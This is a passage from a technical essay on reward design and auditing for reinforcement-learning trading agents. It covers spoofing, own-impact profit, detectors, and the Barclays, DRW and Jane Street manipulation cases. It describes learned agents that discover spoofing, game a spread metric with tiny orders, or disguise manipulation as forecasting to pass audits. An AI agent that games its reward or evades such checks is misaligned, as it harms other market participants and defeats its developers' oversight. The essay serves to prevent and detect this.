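|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the weight leaves 69% of the profit because smaller trades are much cheaper. The agent cuts its trades to 46% of their former size, which reduces own-impact profit to 43% of what it was but costs to only 21%. The calculation applies to any pattern of trades in this model, not just the two-speed plan, because changing the size of every trade by the same factor always scales the gains and the costs in this way. (It breaks down if the agent reaches its limit of 15 units per step.)

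For the benchmark manipulator, whose gain is proportional to the number of units it buys, the share left at a weight of w is 2w − w², which is 75% when w is one half and 19% when w is one tenth.

A bid-ask spread makes a reduced weight more effective because the spread can turn a small weighted gain into a loss. Mani's ten-day scheme stops paying once w falls below 0.31, but he can run it for longer. If he buys for m days and sells for m days, his own-impact profit is 25m² + 75m dollars and the spread costs him 100m dollars. With a weight of 0.1, the scheme pays again from 38 days each way, provided the lopsided price response lasts that long. Only a weight of zero removes the incentive for every length of scheme.

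The nearest method in existing market-making research also reduces the weight on some gains, but it uses a different rule to select them. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues, 2018) divides profit into what the agent earns relative to the mid price and the change in the value of its holding. It subtracts a fraction η of any gain on the holding but leaves losses unchanged. The aim is to discourage speculation so that the agent earns its money from the spread.

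The agents were trained on reconstructed order books for ten European stocks from 2010. With η at 0.6, profits varied less for all ten stocks than those of the same agent without the deduction. Average profit rose for five stocks and fell for the other five. For HSBC shares, increasing η to about 0.1 was enough to shift the agent from large, one-sided holdings towards small ones.

This experiment doesn't show whether the method prevents manipulation, because the simulator replayed past data and the agent's orders had no effect on prices. But we can apply the formula to the earlier examples. Mani's holding gains $5,500 while he buys, so with η at 0.6 the developer deducts $3,300 and his reward is −$1,050. The analyst makes the same purchases with the same gain, and so gets the same reward. The spoofer's holding gains $40, which leaves a reward of $36, compared with $20 for the honest market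 maker. So this method punishes good research as severely as Mani's scheme and still rewards spoofing more than honest market making.

Later work uses the idea to control risk. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) adds a separate reward for trading at good prices and a penalty that grows with the square of the holding. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards over 150 test sessions. The reward with an inventory penalty was the most profitable, the one with reduced gains came second, and plain profit did much worse.

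### Penalising harm to the market

The fourth reward follows Kyle and Viswanathan and ignores where the profit comes from. Let a be the increase in mean squared pricing error and b the increase in the spread, both compared with a market without the agent. The developer pays cash profit minus a penalty that applies only if both are positive:

R₄ = cash profit − k × max(0, min(a/a₀, b/b₀))

The developer chooses k and the two scales, a₀ and b₀. While Mani is buying, a is 0.285, and his scheme eventually widens the spread by two cents. If a₀ is 0.1 and b₀ is one cent, the two ratios are 2.85 and 2. The penalty is k times the smaller ratio, so it exceeds his $2,250 profit if k is above $1,125. The analyst makes the price more accurate and incurs no penalty. The scales set how much inaccuracy counts as equal to a cent of spread, and no theory determines what they should be.

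Researchers have added market quality to rewards before. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) traces the use of reinforcement learning in market making to a 2001 study by Chan and Shelton, and describes rewards that combine profit, small holdings and better market quality.

The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of an agent's actions led to a later reward or penalty. Suppliers widen the spread only after they have learned to expect Mani, so no single trade causes the change. A penalty may also come too late to matter, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps later carries less than 1% of its full weight. Cash profit alone doesn't solve the problem either, because Mani pays little of the cost he creates. A spread two cents wider costs him $200 on his next 20,000 shares, while everyone else pays $2,250.

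A developer can avoid assigning credit to individual trades by scoring each policy as a whole. Zhou and colleagues trained their agent with an evolutionary method, a relative of the genetic algorithm, that needs only one score per candidate policy. R₄ could be that score, but every candidate would need a simulated market in which the suppliers had adapted to it. If training compares 10,000 candidates and adapting the suppliers to each one takes 1,000 simulations, the total is ten million simulations.

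Even if R₄ is measured perfectly, it doesn't penalize an agent that causes only one of the two harms. For the trader with the private contract, b is zero, so the reward is the full $29,400. An agent might also learn to narrow the measured spread by placing an order for 100 shares inside it, which reduces b without offering much liquidity. Measuring the cost of trading 1,000 shares would make this harder. For an agent with external holdings, the developer would need to add a separate penalty for inaccuracy at the moment the benchmark is set.

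### Training with a detector

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd instead penalised behaviour that looks like spoofing. His simulated market had 1,000 slow traders and ten fast ones that predicted price movements from the order book. He first wrote a program that spoofed on purpose, and he recorded every trader's orders. He then trained a neural network to recognise the spoofer from sequences of 20 actions. The network misclassified 37 of about 520,000 test sequences, using only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side.

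Next, Byrd trained trading agents to maximise profit. One could only buy at the available price, sell or wait, and it made about $400 a day. Another, which could also place and cancel limit orders, learned to spoof and made between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of those orders.

He then tried two ways of using the detector, whose score Θ runs from zero to one. The first multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by 1 − Θ, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.8 earned a reward of $20. The second, called action reranking, left the reward alone and made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

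| Agent | Average detector score | Agent's daily profit | Order-book traders' daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place limit orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained (2,500-share orders) | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that both methods let the agent make a good profit without learning to spoof, and the detector scores support this. But the agents trained with the detector earned about 50 times as much as the one that couldn't place limit orders, and the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to the other agent. The extra profit might come from honest use of limit orders, or from misleading these traders in ways the detector missed because it had learned from a single hand-written strategy. Splitting the agents' profits with paired runs would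 help to distinguish the two, but Byrd did not do this.

The unconstrained agent in the comparison also wasn't the most profitable. The same kind of agent made $120,997 with 1,500-share orders, so the constrained agents kept about 17% of the highest spoofing profit rather than a third.

Reranking also has a technical flaw when estimated values are negative. Byrd multiplies the agent's estimate of each action's value by 1 − Θ before turning the estimates into probabilities. If an action has an estimated value of −10 and a score Θ of 0.9, its value becomes −1, and the agent becomes more likely to choose it. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this.

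*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) suggests placing a component like Byrd's beside each trading model. It also suggests running a more general detector on all of a firm's orders, to catch spoofing that several agents carry out together.

### Which reward to use

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a reward that removes or discounts own-impact profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues leave explicit constraints against manipulation to future work. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) defines a separate reward for each type of trader, but its "manipulator" earns a bonus for changing its position often, whatever the source of its profit. The recommendations below therefore rest on the calculations above, not on experiments.

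The first step is to leave external holdings out of the reward. The agent can't affect the h × m₀ part of a contract's payment, so removing the whole payment has the same effect on its incentives as removing only the manipulative part. It also doesn't require an estimate of price impact. If the agent's job is to hedge the contract, the developer needs to keep h × m₀ in the reward and therefore needs that estimate.

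For the agent's own trades, R₂ over whole round trips is the best default. R₁ is reasonable for an agent whose orders are too small to cost much in price impact, such as a market maker with a tight limit on its holdings. R₁ is also less sensitive to noise, because random errors in the estimated displacement cancel out on average. R₃ is a compromise for a developer who can't reduce the noise in any other way, and the weight should be as small as the noise allows. R₄ is too slow and compute-intensive to use throughout training, but the developer can use it to choose between a few finished policies.

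These rewards fail in different ways when the impact estimate is wrong. Suppose the developer's estimate of the displacement is half or double the true figure at every trade:

| Estimated displacement | Mani, R₁ or R₂ | Mani, R₃ with w = 0.5 | Analyst, R₁ | Analyst, R₂ or R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true figure | +$625 | +$1,438 | +$4,500 | +$2,250 |
| Correct | −$1,000 | +$625 | +$6,750 | +$2,250 |
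| Double the true figure | −$4,250 | −$1,000 | +$11,250 | +$2,250 |

Under R₂, the analyst's reward is correct in every row, because it depends only on the sign of own-impact profit. Under R₁, overestimating the displacement encourages the analyst to buy even more. For Mani, underestimating is the dangerous mistake, because his scheme earns a positive reward under R₁ and R₂ once the estimate falls below 69% of the true displacement. If the developer measures from the halfway price to avoid penalising honest round trips, that threshold rises to 90%, which leaves much less room for error.

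With R₄, the error comes from the simulator. If simulated prices respond too strongly, an honest analyst's purchases may appear to push the price past the share's value, so the developer penalises useful research. If simulated prices respond too weakly, manipulation looks less harmful than it is.

Getting the shape of the price response wrong can be as bad as getting its size wrong. A developer who wrongly assumes a symmetric response would give Mani a reward of $1,250 under either R₁ or R₂. An agent in training tries so many schemes that it is likely to find the ones whose price impact the model underestimates. The developer can make this harder by calculating the reward under several impact models that fit the data and using the lowest result. With both the symmetric and the lopsided model, Mani's reward is −$1,000 again. This method can penalize agents that forecast well, because one of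 the models may attribute a price rise to their purchases when they only predicted it.

No estimate of the displacement helps with the market maker that spoofs to attract more trades at unchanged quotes. Its own-impact profit is zero, so its reward under R₁, R₂ and R₃ is $10,000 for spoofing and $7,000 for honest trading. If an agent can place and cancel limit orders, the developer should also either rerun the simulation without the orders that never trade and deduct whatever the agent gained from them, or add a detector like Byrd's that has been trained on more than one kind of spoofer.

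## Auditing a trained agent and using the result as legal evidence

After training an agent on one of these rewards, a developer still has to check what it learned. The check can use the same three-part split, but it should use new random seeds and a different impact model. An audit that reused the impact model from training would miss any scheme whose price impact that model underestimates.

### The audit procedure

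1. Fix the conventions in writing before running anything. Measure displacement halfway between the mid prices before and after each trade, define when a round trip ends, and keep measuring until the last trade or the last fixing that affects the agent's holdings, whichever is later.
2. List every external holding whose value depends on a price the agent can move. The list should cover the whole firm, including options, convertible bonds and private contracts that belong to other trading desks.
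3. Run paired simulations with and without the agent's orders, and report the three parts of its profit with a margin of error under each plausible impact model.
4. Repeat the test in a market where manipulation pays and in one where it doesn't.
5. Inspect the round trips with the largest own-impact profit, along with a random sample of the others.

The margin of error matters most when an agent appears to pass. Suppose own-impact profit averages $12 a round trip, with a standard deviation of $100. From 400 pairs of runs, the 95% confidence interval is about $2 to $22, so the profit is probably real. From 100 pairs, it is about −$8 to $32. Passing the agent because this interval includes zero would be wrong, since a firm could then get any agent passed by running too few tests.

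The firm should decide in advance how much own-impact profit it will tolerate, say $2 a round trip, and pass the agent only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Getting the margin of error down to $2 takes about 9,600 pairs. With that many, an agent whose true own-impact profit is zero would still fail half the time by chance, so the firm should plan for more pairs.

An informed agent can also hide a scheme behind the ordinary cost of its price impact, as in the earlier example of an agent that trades like the analyst and then like Mani. The developer can expose this by running extra episodes with neutral information inputs. An agent following the analyst's strategy would then have no reason to trade, but one following Mani's would continue.

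For the fourth step, Mani's market could serve as the one where manipulation is profitable. In the other market, purchases and sales could both move the quotes by ten cents, with a spread of twelve cents. The developer should first run two scripted traders through both markets, one copying Mani and one copying the analyst. The audit isn't ready to use on an agent if it misses the Mani copy in Mani's market or flags the analyst copy in either market.

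A finished agent may trade identically in both markets because its inputs contain no information about how prices respond. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained seems to have traded much the same way at three levels of volatility. So it is also worth retraining the agent from scratch in each market. If it learns a round trip only where the round trip is profitable, the developer knows that training was rewarding that profit.

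External holdings need their own test, in which the developer reverses the holding and then removes it. If an agent buys before the close when a high price helps the firm, sells when a low price helps, and otherwise does nothing, it may be moving the benchmark, or it may be unwinding a hedge. Suppose a firm has a contract that pays 100,000 times the closing price and has sold 100,000 borrowed shares as a hedge. It buys back all the shares at the close, which raises the closing price by 30 cents. The firm gains $30,000 on the contract but pays $30,000 more for the shares, so its own-impact profit is zero. The trader in the earlier example had the same contract but bought only 3,000 shares, so it kept nearly all of the gain.

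Ranking trades by estimated own-impact profit also pushes trades with large positive estimation errors to the top. If 10,000 honest round trips each have a true own-impact profit of zero and a standard error of $100, the highest estimate will be around $385. The developer should therefore measure the top trades again with fresh control runs, where the estimates for honest trades will mostly fall back towards zero.

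| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Own-impact profit is clearly positive under every plausible model, and the agent would lose money without it | Block deployment |
| The agent's trades move a benchmark in the firm's favour, and the gain far exceeds the extra cost of the trades | Block deployment |
| The agent keeps trading profitably when its information is neutral, and liquidity profit doesn't explain it | Block deployment |
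| The impact models disagree about the sign of own-impact profit | Explain, and collect more data first |
| The agent regularly gains from orders that never trade | Explain, and block if no honest reason turns up |
| A few round trips stand out but the average is clean | Explain those trades |
| Own-impact profit is positive only when measured from the mid price before each trade | Note the convention |

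### What a clean result proves

A court may have little use for an agent's average profit in simulated markets, because attempted manipulation can also be illegal. Article 15 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits it, and US regulators bring cases over it. If Mani had tried his scheme in the second test market, where sales move the quotes as far as purchases do, his purpose would have been the same, even though he would have lost $200 and his own-impact profit at the halfway price would have been exactly zero.

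A clean split is therefore no defence in itself. It also doesn't rule out spoofing that wins more trades at unchanged quotes.

A positive figure doesn't prove guilt either, because it measures what happened to the price, not what anyone intended. It may matter most in law as evidence of what the firm knew when it deployed the agent. This gives firms a reason to avoid the audit, unless the law also penalises them for skipping it.

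### Losses in one market and gains in another

Prosecutors have long used a loss in one market alongside a larger gain in a linked one as evidence, which is cruder than splitting profit into manipulative and legitimate parts. The loss and the gain correspond to the trigger and target that Ledgerwood and Carpenter describe.

In July 2013, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that Barclays traders had bought and sold electricity in the western United States between 2006 and 2008 to move daily price indices, while the bank held swaps, contracts whose payments depended on those indices. The commission treated losses on the electricity as evidence that the traders weren't trading it for its own sake, but said that profitable trades could also be manipulative. It also had the traders' messages about moving prices, so it didn't have to prove intent from the losses alone. It ordered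 Barclays to pay $435 million in penalties and give up $34.9 million in profits. Barclays contested the order in court and settled in 2017 for $105 million, so no court decided whether the evidence was enough.

The CFTC took Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, to trial and lost. DRW held a thinly traded futures contract on interest rate swaps. Each day the exchange set a settlement price, which determined how much DRW received or paid on its holding. Bids placed in a short afternoon window could affect that price, and DRW bid during the window above the price the exchange would otherwise have used.

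Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exchange would otherwise have set the settlement price at $100. DRW thinks the contract is worth $103 and bids $102, which becomes the settlement price. On 1,000 contracts, DRW receives an extra $2,000 that day, all of which is own-impact profit. But the bid also moves the price closer to DRW's estimate of the contract's true value, and anyone who thinks $102 is too high can sell to DRW at that price.

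In 2018, Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW, writing, "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties". According to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC not to appeal NY Court ruling in market manipulation case*, he found that DRW honestly wanted to trade at the prices it bid and believed that the settlement prices reflected supply and demand. He saw no credible evidence that its bids had scared other traders away, and the CFTC conceded that the bids broke no exchange rule.

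The law firm Skadden (2018) pointed out that the ruling conflicts with several CFTC settlements in which the agency had treated trading as attempted manipulation if the trader meant to affect a settlement price, even if they were also hedging. Sullivan rejected the idea that intending to influence the price makes a trade illegitimate. The CFTC didn't appeal, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, so the disagreement remains.

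The developer of a learning agent would find it hard to copy DRW's defence. DRW could call witnesses to explain why they thought the contract was underpriced. A developer could offer the agent's stored inputs and a separate model's estimate of the asset's value, and show that the agent bid below that estimate and kept what it bought. This would show that the bids made sense even without their effect on the settlement price, but not that the agent placed them for that reason.

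### Jane Street in India

In the most detailed recent case, from July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving share prices to profit on much larger holdings of options. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the interim order.

The case centres on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 banks' shares. Call options on the index gain value when it rises, and put options gain value when it falls. Their payout on expiry day depends on the index's closing level. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the shares, after converting the options to an equivalent amount of shares. A trader could therefore move the index by trading in the much smaller share market and profit in the options market.

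That morning, Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore of the banks' shares and futures. (₹1 crore is ten million rupees, then worth about $120,000.) At the same time, it bought puts and sold calls together equivalent to selling ₹32,115 crore of shares. From 11:49, it sold the shares and futures. It lost ₹61.6 crore on them and made ₹734.9 crore on the options.

SEBI also added up the firm's profit by instrument from January 2023 to March 2025:

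| Instrument | Profit (₹ crore) |
|---|---|
| Index options | +43,289 |
| Stock options | +900 |
| Index futures | −191 |
| Stock futures | −7,208 |
| Shares | −288 |
| Total | +36,502 |

SEBI argues that systematic losses in shares and futures are themselves a sign of fraud, and quotes India's Supreme Court: "Nobody intentionally trades for loss." This argument is weak as a general rule, because a firm that hedges its options with futures will usually lose on the futures when the options make money. The table would look much the same for an honest firm with very profitable options.

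The choice of days also weakens the comparison. SEBI started from the 30 days on which Jane Street made the most money on Bank Nifty options and ended up with 18, so the large option profits on those days partly reflect how it chose them. SEBI itself says that profits don't indicate illegality and that its findings rest on the trading patterns.

Those patterns are harder to explain. Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that the trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", that is, to reduce how much it would gain or lose when the index moved. But the morning purchases offset only about 14% of the options exposure. The firm then began selling the shares while its bearish exposure in the expiring options was still growing towards a peak of ₹46,621 crore at 13:53. Those sales increased its overall bet on a fall, unless it had other positions missing from SEBI's figures.

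The audit's hedging test gives a similar result for 10 July 2024, when SEBI says Jane Street pushed the index down in the last hour. The firm sold ₹2,800 crore of shares and futures while holding options equivalent to a ₹44,154 crore bet on a fall. If it was unwinding a hedge, the hedge covered about 6% of the bet. Any drop its sales caused would have earned it roughly 16 times as much on the options as it cost on the sales.

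SEBI's evidence that Jane Street moved the index is much less convincing. For every trade, SEBI took the difference from the last traded price and attributed it to whoever was trading. On this measure, Jane Street's purchases on the morning of 17 January raised ICICI Bank's share price by ₹1,653 and everyone else lowered it by ₹1,659. The shares opened at ₹994, so the measure implies that without Jane Street they would have fallen to about minus ₹665.

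This happens because the measure counts the bid-ask spread repeatedly. Suppose the quotes stay at $10.00 and $10.10 while one trader buys a share at the offer 100 times, and after each purchase somebody else sells one at the bid. The measure credits the buyer with raising the price by $10 and the sellers with lowering it by $10, although the mid price never moved. Under the same method, Jane Street's selling of State Bank of India shares on 10 July counts as raising their price by ₹104.

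The firm's purchases may still have raised the index. It accounted for 15% to 25% of trading in most of the banks' shares that morning, and the index rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes. A bearish position of ₹32,115 crore gains roughly ₹32 crore for each 0.1% fall in the index, so the firm would have recovered its loss on the shares and futures if its purchases had kept the index only about 0.2%, or 90 points, too high while it built the position. But SEBI didn't estimate the undisturbed price, so its order can't show how much of the ₹734.9 crore was own-impact profit.

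SEBI treated all of the option profit on the suspect days, ₹4,844 crore (about $570 million), as illegal gain. It refused to deduct the losses on shares and futures, calling them a cost of the scheme. Those losses came to ₹201 crore on the 18 days, about 4% of the total, so the deduction matters far less than the missing estimate of how much profit came from the trader's own effect on prices. If half of the option profit came from correctly predicting a fall, the rest would be about ₹2,400 crore.

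SEBI relied on repetition to show intent. It found the morning and afternoon pattern on 15 days and inferred that the reversal was planned, writing that "JS Group and its trading systems were aware" that prices were artificial. An agent that learned such a pattern would repeat it even more reliably than a person, so a regulator could infer that the trades were planned even if nobody had planned them.

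Jane Street denies manipulation (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It has argued before the Securities Appellate Tribunal that earlier examinations by SEBI and the exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI replied that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trading (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026).

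In the dispute before the tribunal, Jane Street wants order logs showing times, prices, quantities and counterparties. SEBI says it has handed over everything it relied on, and that the counterparties' identities are irrelevant because it alleges no collusion. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and SEBI described the case as still under investigation. SEBI had lifted its trading ban after the firm deposited the disputed sum in escrow. Anyone estimating the undisturbed price would need the full order logs but would have little need for the counterparties' names.

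In September 2026, SEBI used similar reasoning against two smaller, related companies. It accused them of distorting futures prices with alternating trades to make money on options in less liquid shares (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026).

### A definition that doesn't need intent

If intent is this hard to prove for a firm run by people, it may be impossible to prove for an agent that learned its strategy. *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* (Barr et al.) proposes defining manipulation by conduct, without requiring human intent.

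Such a rule might, for example, prohibit a trader from doing more than a fifth of the trading just before a benchmark is set while holding a much larger position that gains from those trades. A court could apply it to a learning agent as easily as to a person, and a developer could build it into the agent's limits.

The objection is that such rules would deter useful trading. Fischel and Ross had already raised this objection against bans on manipulative trades in general. In the DRW case, a rule against bidding in a settlement window while holding the contract would have prohibited the firm's bids, although the judge found them honest and they may have made the price more accurate.

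Even a fairly accurate rule would flag mostly honest traders if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 traders manipulate, and the rule flags 95% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 95 manipulators and 495 honest traders. If each faced a large fine, many honest traders would avoid trading at the close, and the closing price would become easier to move.

A less drastic rule would require the firm to explain the conduct rather than make it an offence. The firm would have to show that information, liquidity or hedging accounted for the profit, and the three-part split would be a natural way to do so. This would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the agent's inputs and knows its external holdings. It would also favour large firms, which can afford thousands of paired simulations.

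### What regulators ask for

Regulators have recognised the problem but have mostly not asked for this kind of evidence. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, and that they could facilitate collusion or manipulation without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

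The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires firms to test their algorithms before using them, review them every year and monitor their orders for signs of manipulation. Neither the committee's report nor the regulation requires a firm to show where an algorithm's profit came from. SEBI came closer when it demanded that Jane Street explain its trades, but it did so only after making an accusation.

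The EU regulation already requires high-frequency traders to keep time-stamped records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. To audit a learning agent, a regulator would also need the inputs the agent received, a copy of its policy from the day in question and a list of the firm's external holdings.
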